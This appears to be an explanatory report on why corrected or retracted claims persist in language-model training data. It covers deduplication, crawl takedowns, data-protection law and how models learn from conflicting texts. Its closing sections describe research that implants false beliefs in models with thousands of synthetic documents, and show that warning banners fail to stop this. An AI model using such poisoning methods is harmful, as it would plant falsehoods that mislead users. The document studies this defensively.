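Comparing billions of documents this way would take too long, so the software uses a scrambling function, called a hash function, to convert each sequence into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number across both. If both documents contain that sequence, they have the same smallest number. The chance of a match is therefore exactly s.

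One match proves little, so the software repeats this with many different hash functions. It sorts the results into r groups of b values each and treats two documents as duplicates if all b values agree in at least one group. The chance that one group agrees completely is s^b. The chance that at least one of the r groups does is

P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, used b = 20 and r = 40. At s = 0.9, s^b is about 0.12, and the chance that none of the 40 groups agrees is 0.88^40, or about 0.006, so the software catches about 99% of such pairs. The paper gives 92.5%, which is the result for 20 groups. The table compares these settings with those that Weber and colleagues used to test RedPajama-V2 and those that Idahl and colleagues used to look for overlaps between RefinedGAW and other corpora.

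| Overlap s | Japanese corpus (b = 20, r = 40) | RedPajama-V2 tests (b = 13, r = 9) | RefinedGAW comparison (b = 8, r = 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 1% | 21% |

Suppose a journal retracts a 4,000-word article, and the publisher leaves the text unchanged but adds a 40-word banner at the top. The original contains 3,996 five-word sequences. The marked version contains all of those and 40 more, so if no sequence repeats, s = 3,996 / 4,036, or about 0.99. The banner may be the most important text on the page, but it lowers s by only about 0.01, so with any of the settings in the table, the software is practically certain to treat the two versions as duplicates.

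Corrections inside the text are even harder to detect. If the journal changes one wrong number, only five sequences change and s stays above 0.99.

But if a page shows only a 150-word abstract, the same banner lowers s to about 0.78. With the Japanese corpus's settings, the software would detect the pair as duplicates only 27% of the time. Both versions would usually stay in the corpus, which is better for the correction than keeping one of them at random.

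A mirror site's copy can escape detection in the same way. Suppose the site converted the article from a PDF and the conversion garbled one word in every 28. Each garbled word alters five sequences, which lowers s to 0.7 and the chance of detection to 3%. With the 13-word sequences that Weber and colleagues used, the same damage would lower s to about 0.37. A person would recognize the same article with a few typos, but the software would keep it as a separate document, whatever happened to the publisher's version.

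Cheng and colleagues found examples of such failures. C4's developers had removed repeated three-sentence passages, but the corpus still contained two documents that differed only in spacing. Other surviving pairs differed only in citation numbers. The team also found exact duplicates in one part of RedPajama, even though its developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

Software that deletes repeated paragraphs from training data can also delete corrections. If a publisher puts the same standard sentence on hundreds of retracted papers, the software could delete that sentence from nearly all of them but keep the articles, because each article is unique.

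### Which copy does the software keep?

When the software treats a marked and an unmarked version as the same document, the developer's rule for which copy to keep determines which one the model will see. Okazaki and colleagues kept the copy that Common Crawl had collected most recently. Across their 21 snapshots, this reduced the corpus from 646 million pages to 186 million, and fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 survived. If the publisher's page is the only copy, this rule keeps the corrected version once the crawler has returned to the page. The team tested its models on general Japanese benchmarks, which don't measure whether the rule made their answers more up to date.

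RedPajama-V2 also favours new copies, but its method helps corrections less. Weber and colleagues worked backwards from the April 2023 snapshot to 2014 and flagged every document identical to one they had already seen. A page with a banner isn't identical to the same page without it, so this step flags neither. The team also supplied MinHash values so that users could remove near-duplicates themselves, using their own similarity threshold and rule for which copy to keep.

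The software that Weber and colleagues used for RedPajama-V1 deduplicated each snapshot separately, in pieces, so it often didn't compare the uncorrected and corrected versions of a page, such as captures from 2019 and 2023. Dolma's developers removed documents with identical addresses from their open corpus, according to Okazaki and colleagues' survey of corpora. This keeps either the old or the new capture of a publisher's page, even if the text has changed completely, but it doesn't remove copies on mirror sites, which have different addresses.

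For RefinedGAW, Idahl and colleagues merged only identical texts, kept near-duplicates, and linked the different versions that had appeared at the same URL. A developer could use those links to select the latest version of each page, but would otherwise train on all the versions.

A deduplication rule that keeps the newest copy can also delete the correction. Suppose a crawler captures a publisher's page with a correction banner in March and an unmarked copy from a university site in May. The software matches them and keeps the May copy, discarding the only version with the banner. With three unmarked copies and one marked page, each equally likely to be crawled last, the banner survives one time in four. Without deduplication, the model would have seen the banner once and the article four times, since the marked page contains the article too. Deduplication reduces repetition of the old text,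 which probably affects what the model learns, but it risks removing the correction completely.

The rule would work better if the software had the date when the text last changed. Web servers can send this date with a page, but Thompson found it in only about 17% of Common Crawl's successful captures, both in 2019 and in 2023. Most of those dates were useless for this purpose. Among 7.4 million dated pages from two days in September 2023, 53% gave the exact second of the crawl as the time of the last change, and 70% gave a time within three seconds of it. Many sites assemble each page when a visitor asks for it, so the server dates the page as new even if the article is ten years old. The software then has only the crawl date to use, which on a mirror site may be years later than the text.

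## What happens to training datasets when a page is taken down?

When a publisher takes a page down, later crawls can't collect it, but the copies from earlier crawls remain. To erase the text completely, someone has to remove it separately from the crawl archive, each dataset built on that archive, every downloaded copy of those datasets and any model trained on them, all of which are controlled by different people.

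| Step | Who can act | Who usually hears about it | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source page | The publisher or its web host | Visitors, if the publisher leaves a notice | Every copy made earlier |
| Crawl archive | The archive's operator | Users who check its list of objections | The old snapshot files |
| Derived dataset | Its maintainers | Users who look for a new version | Older versions, and datasets built from them |
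| Downloaded copy | Whoever holds it | Often nobody | Everything, unless the holder deletes it |
| Trained model | Its developer | Often nobody | What the model learned, and any downloaded parameters |

Most of the well-documented takedowns concern copyright, privacy or images of abuse, not false claims. Removal would probably be harder for a page that was merely wrong than these cases suggest, because the law gives complainants less leverage.

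Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, found that an image dataset for training stroke-detection software included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. He told Kaggle, the site that hosted it, that the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it up. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Kaggle took it down by July 2026, after a Canadian dental journal complained about copyrighted photos. The page now shows an error message that gives no reason for the removal, though Kaggle says it notifies the person who uploaded a removed dataset. At least two papers published in 2026 used the images. Another stroke dataset that Barnett had criticised is still online. A July preprint defended using it because more than 100 articles had done so, a figure taken from Barnett's warning about the dataset.

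### What Common Crawl removes

*Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), by Common Crawl's executive director, describes how the archive handles publishers' requests to remove old material. Because of the file format, Common Crawl cannot edit published files "without breaking their integrity", so its staff leave the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hide them from the public search tools. By this account, the captured text stays in the old files. Hiding an address stops people from looking up that page, but developers who build a corpus usually download whole files and never use the search tools.

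Skrenta was replying to an article in *The Atlantic* of 4 November 2025. Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles by the *New York Times* and by publishers that the Danish Rights Alliance represents. Tobitt (2026) recounts in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that *The Atlantic* found articles from both groups still available. The magazine also reported that Common Crawl appeared not to have changed any of its content files since 2016 and seemed to be "lying to publishers".

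Skrenta denied that. He wrote that a "no captures" search result reflects how Common Crawl builds its index, and that nobody there had ever claimed removal was instantaneous or complete. Both sides therefore agree that old files can still contain pages that a publisher has asked Common Crawl to remove, but they disagree about whether Common Crawl misled the publishers. The *New York Times* articles are probably still in the old snapshots, whatever the search tools show.

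In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to Tobitt, the letter alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said much later that the cost of fixing technical problems had prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined to comment.

In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a registry of legal opt-out requests because, it said, many users did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry includes the BBC, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, another trade body, covers more than 900 news sites. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the alliance asked for a warning on the registry against unauthorised use and for removal from the archive. Work on the registry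 was continuing in June 2026, according to *Common Crawl Foundation* (Skrenta, 2026).

But the registry lists site owners who don't want their pages copied, and it doesn't identify which of those pages were wrong. A developer who followed it would drop a newspaper's corrected articles along with the uncorrected ones, and would still keep any copies from other sites.

### Cleaned versions and old copies

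Maintainers of a derived dataset can publish a new version without the unwanted material. The German nonprofit LAION did so for LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) says it learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication.

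On 30 August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset. Its staff had compared the original dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied mainly by two child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links. LAION thinks more than half of these were already dead. It also removed links to ordinary photos of children after complaints from Human Rights Watch (2024).

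Anyone who still has the old version can clean it by deleting whatever is missing from the new one. LAION also dropped tens of millions of other links, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which few were illegal. The maintainers of a text corpus could distribute corrections in much the same way. But each holder has to clean their own copy, and LAION cannot tell who has done so.

If a dataset contains only links, deleting an image from its site keeps it out of later downloads, whereas a corpus that stores text still has its copy after the page is deleted. Deletion does not affect copies that people have already saved. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* describes a collection of YouTube videos whose creator said it contained only links. Researchers found it in an unprotected Dropbox folder in April 2021, about five years after its supposed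 withdrawal. The folder held the videos themselves, including some that had since been deleted from YouTube or made private.

Cleaning LAION-5B did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the dataset had been a source for leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted developers to withdraw the affected models too. In the same week, the company Runway removed one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users then uploaded a copy there, labelled as a mirror.

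Removal should be easier for computer code, because each GitHub repository has an owner who can prove their identity. BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack, a dataset of openly licensed code, in October 2022, and let owners opt out. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that by 31 October 2022, nine people had submitted opt-out requests covering 299 repositories. The dataset contained 138 of them, and BigCode removed those from version 1.1 that December.

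By the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had opted out. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone who downloads The Stack, BigCode's code dataset, must agree to update their copy to the latest usable version. This is one of the few written requirements in the field to carry removals through to downloaded copies. But people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, and the requirement is hard to enforce at that scale. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that when owners opt out, copies of their code in other people's repositories are difficult to remove, and that nobody had a reliable way to remove particular information from a trained model.

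BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months but warned that the schedule could change. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer posting as arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained the developer's code, although BigCode had removed that code in version 2.1. BigCode had also trained its next model, StarCoder2, on version 2.0.1. If version 2.1 came out after the training, BigCode did not break its own rule, but it still trained the model on the developer's code.

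Hugging Face has since released a third version of The Stack, based on a crawl that ended on 7 August 2025. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the dataset had gone years without an update. Hugging Face now removes opted-out code in patch releases. It also publishes a fuller version, which stores each distinct file once, lists every repository that contains it and gives near-identical files a shared number. *The Stack v3* explains that these numbers are meant to help users remove duplicates. The maintainers could also use them to find other copies of a withdrawn file.

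Without such a search, deduplication could even undo a removal. The training version keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, normally the one from the most popular repository, measured by GitHub stars. If that repository's owner opts out and Hugging Face rebuilds the set, a copy from the next most popular repository could replace the removed file.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

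When nobody publishes a cleaned version, people often keep using the old data. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, surveillance video from Duke University. Their creators withdrew both datasets in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. The researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or a dataset derived from it.

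Within that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Scaling up from the sample gives roughly 275 and 370 uses that year. Some of these papers may report experiments run before the withdrawal, but the team missed some derivatives and regards its counts as lower bounds.

Much of this use came through derivatives. In an earlier count described by Princeton CITP, the same group found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives after the withdrawal. At least 116 of them used a derived dataset. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. MS-Celeb-1M was available in full from two download sites. Five derived datasets also contained its images, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it.

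Poor communication may have contributed. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken the dataset down "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly for breaking research-ethics rules, but not through an official channel. One of the two dataset pages ended up with filler text, and the other stopped loading. Microsoft's licence, which had banned redistribution, disappeared with the site that displayed it. A retracted paper that follows NISO's recommendations at least keeps a marked page at its old address.

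The problem continued after 2021. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes the use of withdrawn datasets in peer-reviewed papers as "not uncommon". Its example of a good notice is a warning on the website Papers with Code that nobody should use Tiny Images, a withdrawn image collection. Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, so readers can no longer find the warning there.

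The best-known case involving text is Books3, a dataset of about 197,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser released in 2020. The research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, an open corpus that developers used to train Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Meta also used Books3 to train LLaMA. In August 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance got the main download site to remove the dataset, and Hugging Face later disabled its page for it. By then all four models were public.

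The takedown did change what later users could get. RedPajama-V1 lost its books section, for example, so the public corpus is now smaller than the one its developers trained on. But the takedown did not remove private copies. US court records show that Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors and to destroy its files from two other pirate libraries. The judge had left Books3 out of the class action, and the settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model.

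### Does blocking crawlers keep the correction out?

Many publishers try to keep their pages out of training data by listing unwanted crawlers in robots.txt, a text file on their site. Compliance is voluntary, although Skrenta says Common Crawl's crawler obeys. The crawler checks the file before it fetches a page, so a block stops future collection but leaves earlier captures in the archive.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the spread of these blocks across about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open corpora, including C4. In the year to April 2024, new robots.txt rules completely barred crawlers from more than 5% of C4's text and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. When sites whose terms of service restrict crawling were also counted, 45% of C4 was restricted.

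The percentages describe text that a new crawl could no longer collect if it followed the rules. C4 still contains all of that text as it stood in April 2019. The figures do not show whether crawlers obeyed the rules, how many copies exist on other sites, or how many of the blocked pages had been corrected.

Blocking crawlers could therefore keep a correction out of training data. Suppose a newspaper publishes a false story in 2021, blocks crawlers in 2023 and corrects the story in 2024. The false version remains in old snapshots and on sites that copied it, but the crawler can no longer collect the corrected one. A developer who keeps the newest collected copy of each document would keep the false version.

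The size of this effect depends on how likely the crawler was to return anyway. At the 2022 recapture rate from *ClueWeb22*, an unblocked page would have had about a one-in-three chance of being captured again within a year of the correction. Even without a block, then, the crawler often would not have returned to an ordinary page for years. The effect is probably larger for prominent pages.

Blocking crawlers can also keep some new errors out of a corpus. If the newspaper publishes a false story after it has blocked crawlers, the story can enter only through copies on other sites or crawlers that ignore the block. Nobody seems to have measured whether this effect is larger than the tendency of blocks to preserve old errors. Researchers could test this by comparing how often models repeat errors that were later corrected, for publishers that block crawlers and similar publishers that do not.

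Some blocked publishers may have another way to deliver corrections. The *Financial Times*, News Corp and the Associated Press are all on Common Crawl's registry, and all have licensed articles to OpenAI. A licensed feed could include corrections and withdrawals, but whether it does isn't clear from the public announcements of these deals.

Publishers have also begun to block web archives. By June 2026, about 340 local US news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). If the archive cannot save a page before and after a silent edit, researchers will find it harder to show that the publisher changed the page.

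### Who has a legal duty to pass a correction on?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates such a duty, but only for information about identifiable living people, so it would not help anyone correct the record on a retracted drug trial. It applies to "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Three of its provisions are relevant here.

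- Under Article 16, a person can require a controller to correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay.
- Under Article 17(2), a controller that has published personal data and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased too. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.
- Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data must inform every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

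These provisions leave a gap for corrections to public web pages. Article 17(2) covers published data copied by unknown people, but only when the data is erased. Article 19 covers corrections, but a website owner usually has no list of who copied a page and could argue that informing them all is impossible. News sites may also be exempt, because the GDPR makes exceptions for freedom of expression and EU countries can add exemptions for journalism.

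The duty to notify recipients can be enforced when they are known. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Belgian man who had asked the phone company Proximus to remove him from its directories. Proximus did so, but his details reappeared when it loaded an update from his own phone company that still listed him. The court held that his phone company and the other directory publishers Proximus had sent his details to had to be told by Proximus that he had withdrawn his consent. Regulators could also require Proximus to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. A page removed from a language model's training corpus could reappear in the same way if the developer later added a new crawl containing a copy.

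If a trained model itself contains personal data, Article 16 could require the developer to correct the model and not just its training files, but whether models contain such data is unsettled. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, decided that this must be judged case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

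The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that could test this. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Austria's regulator passed the complaint to Ireland's in September 2024, and in March 2025 the Irish regulator told the news site TechCrunch that it was still handling the case.

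noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed this with correct details such as his home town. ChatGPT stopped giving that answer after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a public ruling by the end of 2025.

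In the US, people can sue for defamation instead. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

In the Holmen and Walters cases, ChatGPT seems to have made up the accusation, so there was no original page to correct. The cases can clarify a developer's duties to a person after a false answer, but they cannot establish whether a publisher that corrects a false story has to tell the developers who copied it.

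## What does a model learn when its training texts disagree?

When a training corpus contains both uncorrected copies of a claim and some corrections, no step in pre-training determines which is right. The loss function still predicts what a model should learn from the mixture, and experimenters have tested how well real models fit that prediction.

### Why the majority answer wins

Suppose 1,000 texts in a corpus contain the same half-sentence about velorin, the invented migraine supplement. In 950 of them the sentence ends with the old finding, that velorin works, and in 50 with the corrected one, that it doesn't. If a model gives the old ending probability q and the corrected ending probability 1 − q, its average loss on those endings is

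L(q) = −[0.95 log q + 0.05 log(1 − q)].

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.95 / q = 0.05 / (1 − q). This gives q = 0.95, so the ideal predictor gives the old answer a 95% probability, equal to its share of the texts.

| Probability given to the old answer | Average loss (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.240 |
| 95% | 0.199 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 5% | 2.849 |

A model that assigned 95% probability to the corrected answer would have about 14 times the loss of one that matched the proportions of answers in the training texts. Further training on the same texts would move it back towards the majority answer.

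What a user sees also depends on how the software picks words from these probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, about one reply in 20 gives the corrected answer. If it always takes the most probable ending, no replies do, and a majority of 51% has the same effect as one of 95%. An equal number of corrected and stale texts is therefore an important threshold. Someone can reach it by adding 900 corrected texts, which makes 950 of each, or by removing 900 stale ones, which leaves 50 of each. Beyond that point, raising the corrected share by a given amount takes more additions than removals.

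| Target share for the corrected answer | Corrected texts to add | Or stale texts to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 900 |
| 90% | 8,500 | 945 |
| 95% | 18,000 | 948 |

A developer would never have to remove more texts than there are stale ones, but there is no limit to how many texts might have to be added instead. A publisher can only add texts, since the developer controls the corpus. The developer has to find the stale texts before removing them. Deduplication would find most of them if they were copies of one manuscript, but not if 950 people had described the trial in their own words.

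The 95% figure is a prediction for a model that has only been pre-trained. Later tuning can change its answer, provided the people or programs scoring its replies have the corrected information.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems with both right and wrong solutions to test how closely they follow the proportions in their training texts. In some corpora, every wrong solution to a type of problem followed the same false rule, while in others the errors were random. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the right solution 49% to 51% of the probability when the alternative followed the false rule, almost exactly its share of the texts. When the alternative contained a random error, the right solution got 54% to 57%.

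When Krestnikov made the consistent false solutions more common in the training data, the models more often assigned them the higher probability. With 60% false texts, the false solution was more probable in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false texts, in 90%. These percentages count pairs, so they needn't match the proportions in the data.

A retracted finding that spreads from one site to another is a consistent error, because every copy gives the same wrong answer. Krestnikov's results suggest that training alone won't filter it out. One false rule did get less than its share of the probability, about 44% at 86 million parameters, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for that. The truth may also be easier to learn in maths, where correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, whereas nothing about the sentence "velorin doesn't work" makes it easier to predict than its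 opposite.

### One model, two answers

The proportion argument applies separately to each context, so a model can learn both answers if something in the text indicates which one will follow. Suppose 40 of the 50 corrected velorin texts contain the word "retracted" before the answer, and none of the 950 stale ones do. For a question that includes the word, the ideal predictor gives the corrected answer. For a question without it, only the stale texts and the other ten corrected ones are relevant, so the old answer gets a probability of 99%, up from 95% without the cue. People who already know about the retraction can still get the correction by including the word in their question.

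Dates can also work as a cue. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, such as a new head of state or football coach. The researchers tested four open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model an undated question ("Who is the chairperson of …?") and a dated one ("As of …, who was the chairperson of …?"), using a date from the newer person's term.

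When the question had no date, each of the four models gave the older name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases. The team then selected the cases in which adding a date reversed that ranking. These were 4.1% to 10.3% of the records for which the model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when it had a date. In these cases the models had evidently learned both names, and putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer one 61% to 81% of the time. That isn't a general success rate, because the team had selected these cases because a date helped. Across all the records, the date raised the newer name's probability per token by only about 9% to 20% on average.

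A text's date is a good cue for superseded facts, such as who chairs a committee, because texts written after the change mostly give the new name. It is less useful for retracted findings. Most later citations of a retracted paper don't mention the retraction, so even a model that had learned to match its answer to the date would often repeat the finding. The word "retracted" is probably a much better cue than the year for these papers.

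Hossain and colleagues also tried to use a model's internal state to predict which questions had two competing answers. Their detectors ranged from slightly worse than chance to modestly better, so developers could not yet rely on them to add a date or a warning only where it was needed.

### How often, and when, a model sees a fact

In real corpora, a fact's frequency is a good predictor of whether a model can recall it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, they counted the training documents that contained both names. The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. For English, the best single cutoff was 108 documents. Predicting that the model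 would know every fact at or above that count, and none below it, was right 82% of the time.

The average retracted biomedical paper has only about 22 citing papers. If nobody else repeated the finding, a model like this might learn neither the claim nor its retraction, and would answer from what it had learned about similar subjects. Claims that spread well beyond journals, to news and health sites, are probably the most likely to persist.

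Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and gave them multiple-choice questions. The models scored between 79% and 89% on facts that appeared in at least 1,024 sentences, and between 26% and 33% on rarer facts, where the larger version of each model beat the smaller one. A larger model may therefore learn a rarely mentioned correction that a smaller one misses, but it may also learn more of the errors that are rarely mentioned.

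Both teams counted how often two names appeared together, whatever the text said about them. An article debunking velorin would count as one more link between "velorin" and "migraine". These counts show that repetition makes an association easier to recall, but they can't show what a model learns when some texts make a claim and others deny it.

The stage of training matters as well as how often a fact appears. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, then trained models on it, so they knew which facts a model had seen at every stage. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. It learned the largest share of new facts in the final 20,000 steps, but also forgot facts during training, including 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. The best period for learning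 differed between types of fact, such as a person's religion and a place's country.

A correction might therefore be more effective near the end of training. But developers usually shuffle documents in ordinary pre-training, so a 2023 retraction notice can come before the 2019 paper it retracts. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because a single snapshot contains few contradictions, so their experiment doesn't show which of two competing answers benefits from coming last.

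They also used their labels to compare texts that named both entities with texts that used phrases such as "the team" or "he". Among frequently mentioned facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out. This is only an association, but it suggests a weakness in many retraction notices. A notice that withdraws "the above article" without mentioning velorin or migraines may do little to change a model's answers about either.

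### Formal prose gets a small advantage

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on conflicting accounts favors some kinds of text over others, as a person might favor a newspaper over an anonymous post. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person, they wrote five short biographies with the first set in one style and five with the second set in another. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B, a model from 2023, on all the biographies. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, selected set of texts.

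The team then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the details from the first style. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

| Styles compared (the score is for the first) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
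| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in another English model and two Chinese ones, and it grew with size among Pythia models. Preferences between sources varied a great deal with the type of detail. Newspapers were preferred to novels on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers.

To explain this, Li and colleagues proposed that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested the idea with conflicting biographies attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies with no named source mostly supported one group. For the others, nothing else supported either group's version. The model still favoured one version for these other people, the one from the group that had usually been in the majority for the first set. It showed almost no preference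 when support for the two groups had been equal.

That could help an error in a respected journal persist. The journal's articles are formal, carefully spelled and mostly consistent with other texts, so the same preference that helps a model ignore a wild social media post may help it learn a retracted result. The retraction notice is just as formal as the article, so style gives it no advantage, and a blogger who debunks the study in casual language may start with a disadvantage. But the effects in the table are modest, and the two versions appeared equally often. A preference of this size would be unlikely to overcome a majority of 19 to one.

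### How many documents does it take to implant a false claim?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a set of documents can replace something a model already knows. It covers 24 false claims in four groups: events after the model's cutoff, false but conceivable recent events, subtle technical errors, and egregious errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

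For each claim, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. Another language model used this description to draft news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then criticised and revised them. This produced about 40,000 documents of around 500 tokens each. The team added the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, on the mixture.

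The researchers use "belief" to mean behaviour they can measure. For example, a model trained on documents stating that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, might use the wrong figure in a recipe or in code for a smart oven. The researchers also told models that they had recently learned something false, asked them to criticise passages containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The implanted claims usually survived, except for some of the egregious ones. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

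To find out how many documents this takes, the team repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. The model typically learned the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), though egregious claims needed more. Simple rewordings of the original description worked about as well as varied documents when the team asked about the claim directly, but varied documents did much more to spread it to related tasks. For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set of documents many times worked nearly as well. Copies of one retracted manuscript on many mirror sites might therefore be enough to teach a model its main finding.

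The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents doesn't apply directly to full training. Half the documents in the fine-tuning set were false, whereas 5 million tokens would be less than a millionth of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion. In full training, a claim's documents are also scattered among billions of others, and the model may forget some of what it learned from them. On the other hand, Slocum and colleagues were often overwriting facts the model already knew, while a model in full training may see the false claim before the true one.

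In another test, the team had a language model rewrite the documents to include well-known real people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. This made no difference to how strongly the claim took hold, which seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found, but the two teams tested different things. Li and colleagues trained a model on two rival accounts in equal numbers, so even a slight preference could decide between them. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents that agreed with each other and changed the credibility of them all, so the change could not favor one account over another.

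Slocum and colleagues mainly changed names and affiliations, while Li and colleagues changed the prose. When Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language with everyday language, which is closer to what Li and colleagues did, the model's belief fell somewhat on some tests. A famous name seems to matter less than writing style, and both probably matter less than how many documents agree.

### Documents marked as false still teach the claim

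An appendix to *Believe It or Not* reports an experiment that comes close to testing the "RETRACTED:" labels that publishers put on withdrawn papers. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document and tried several versions of it. One stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also listed which parts were false. A third described the document as fake and from "Makebelievistan".

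The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Training on the documents still taught the model their claims, even though it easily picked out the warnings and recognised the documents as false when the team asked it directly whether they were trustworthy.

The training formula helps to explain why, because it counts every token and most of the tokens after the warning state the false claim. In a 4,000-word retracted article, a 40-word banner is about 1% of the text, and training on the other 99% rewards the model for predicting the article as published. The model could in principle learn to produce the claim only after a warning, but the formula sets probabilities only for contexts that occur in training, and every training document about the claim began with a warning. The model's answer to a question without a warning therefore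 depended on how it generalised, and it generalised towards the claim.

One variant did prevent this. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats with an instruction that gave the claim, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answer. They suggest that the model had learned the claim as part of a role, separate from its ordinary answers.

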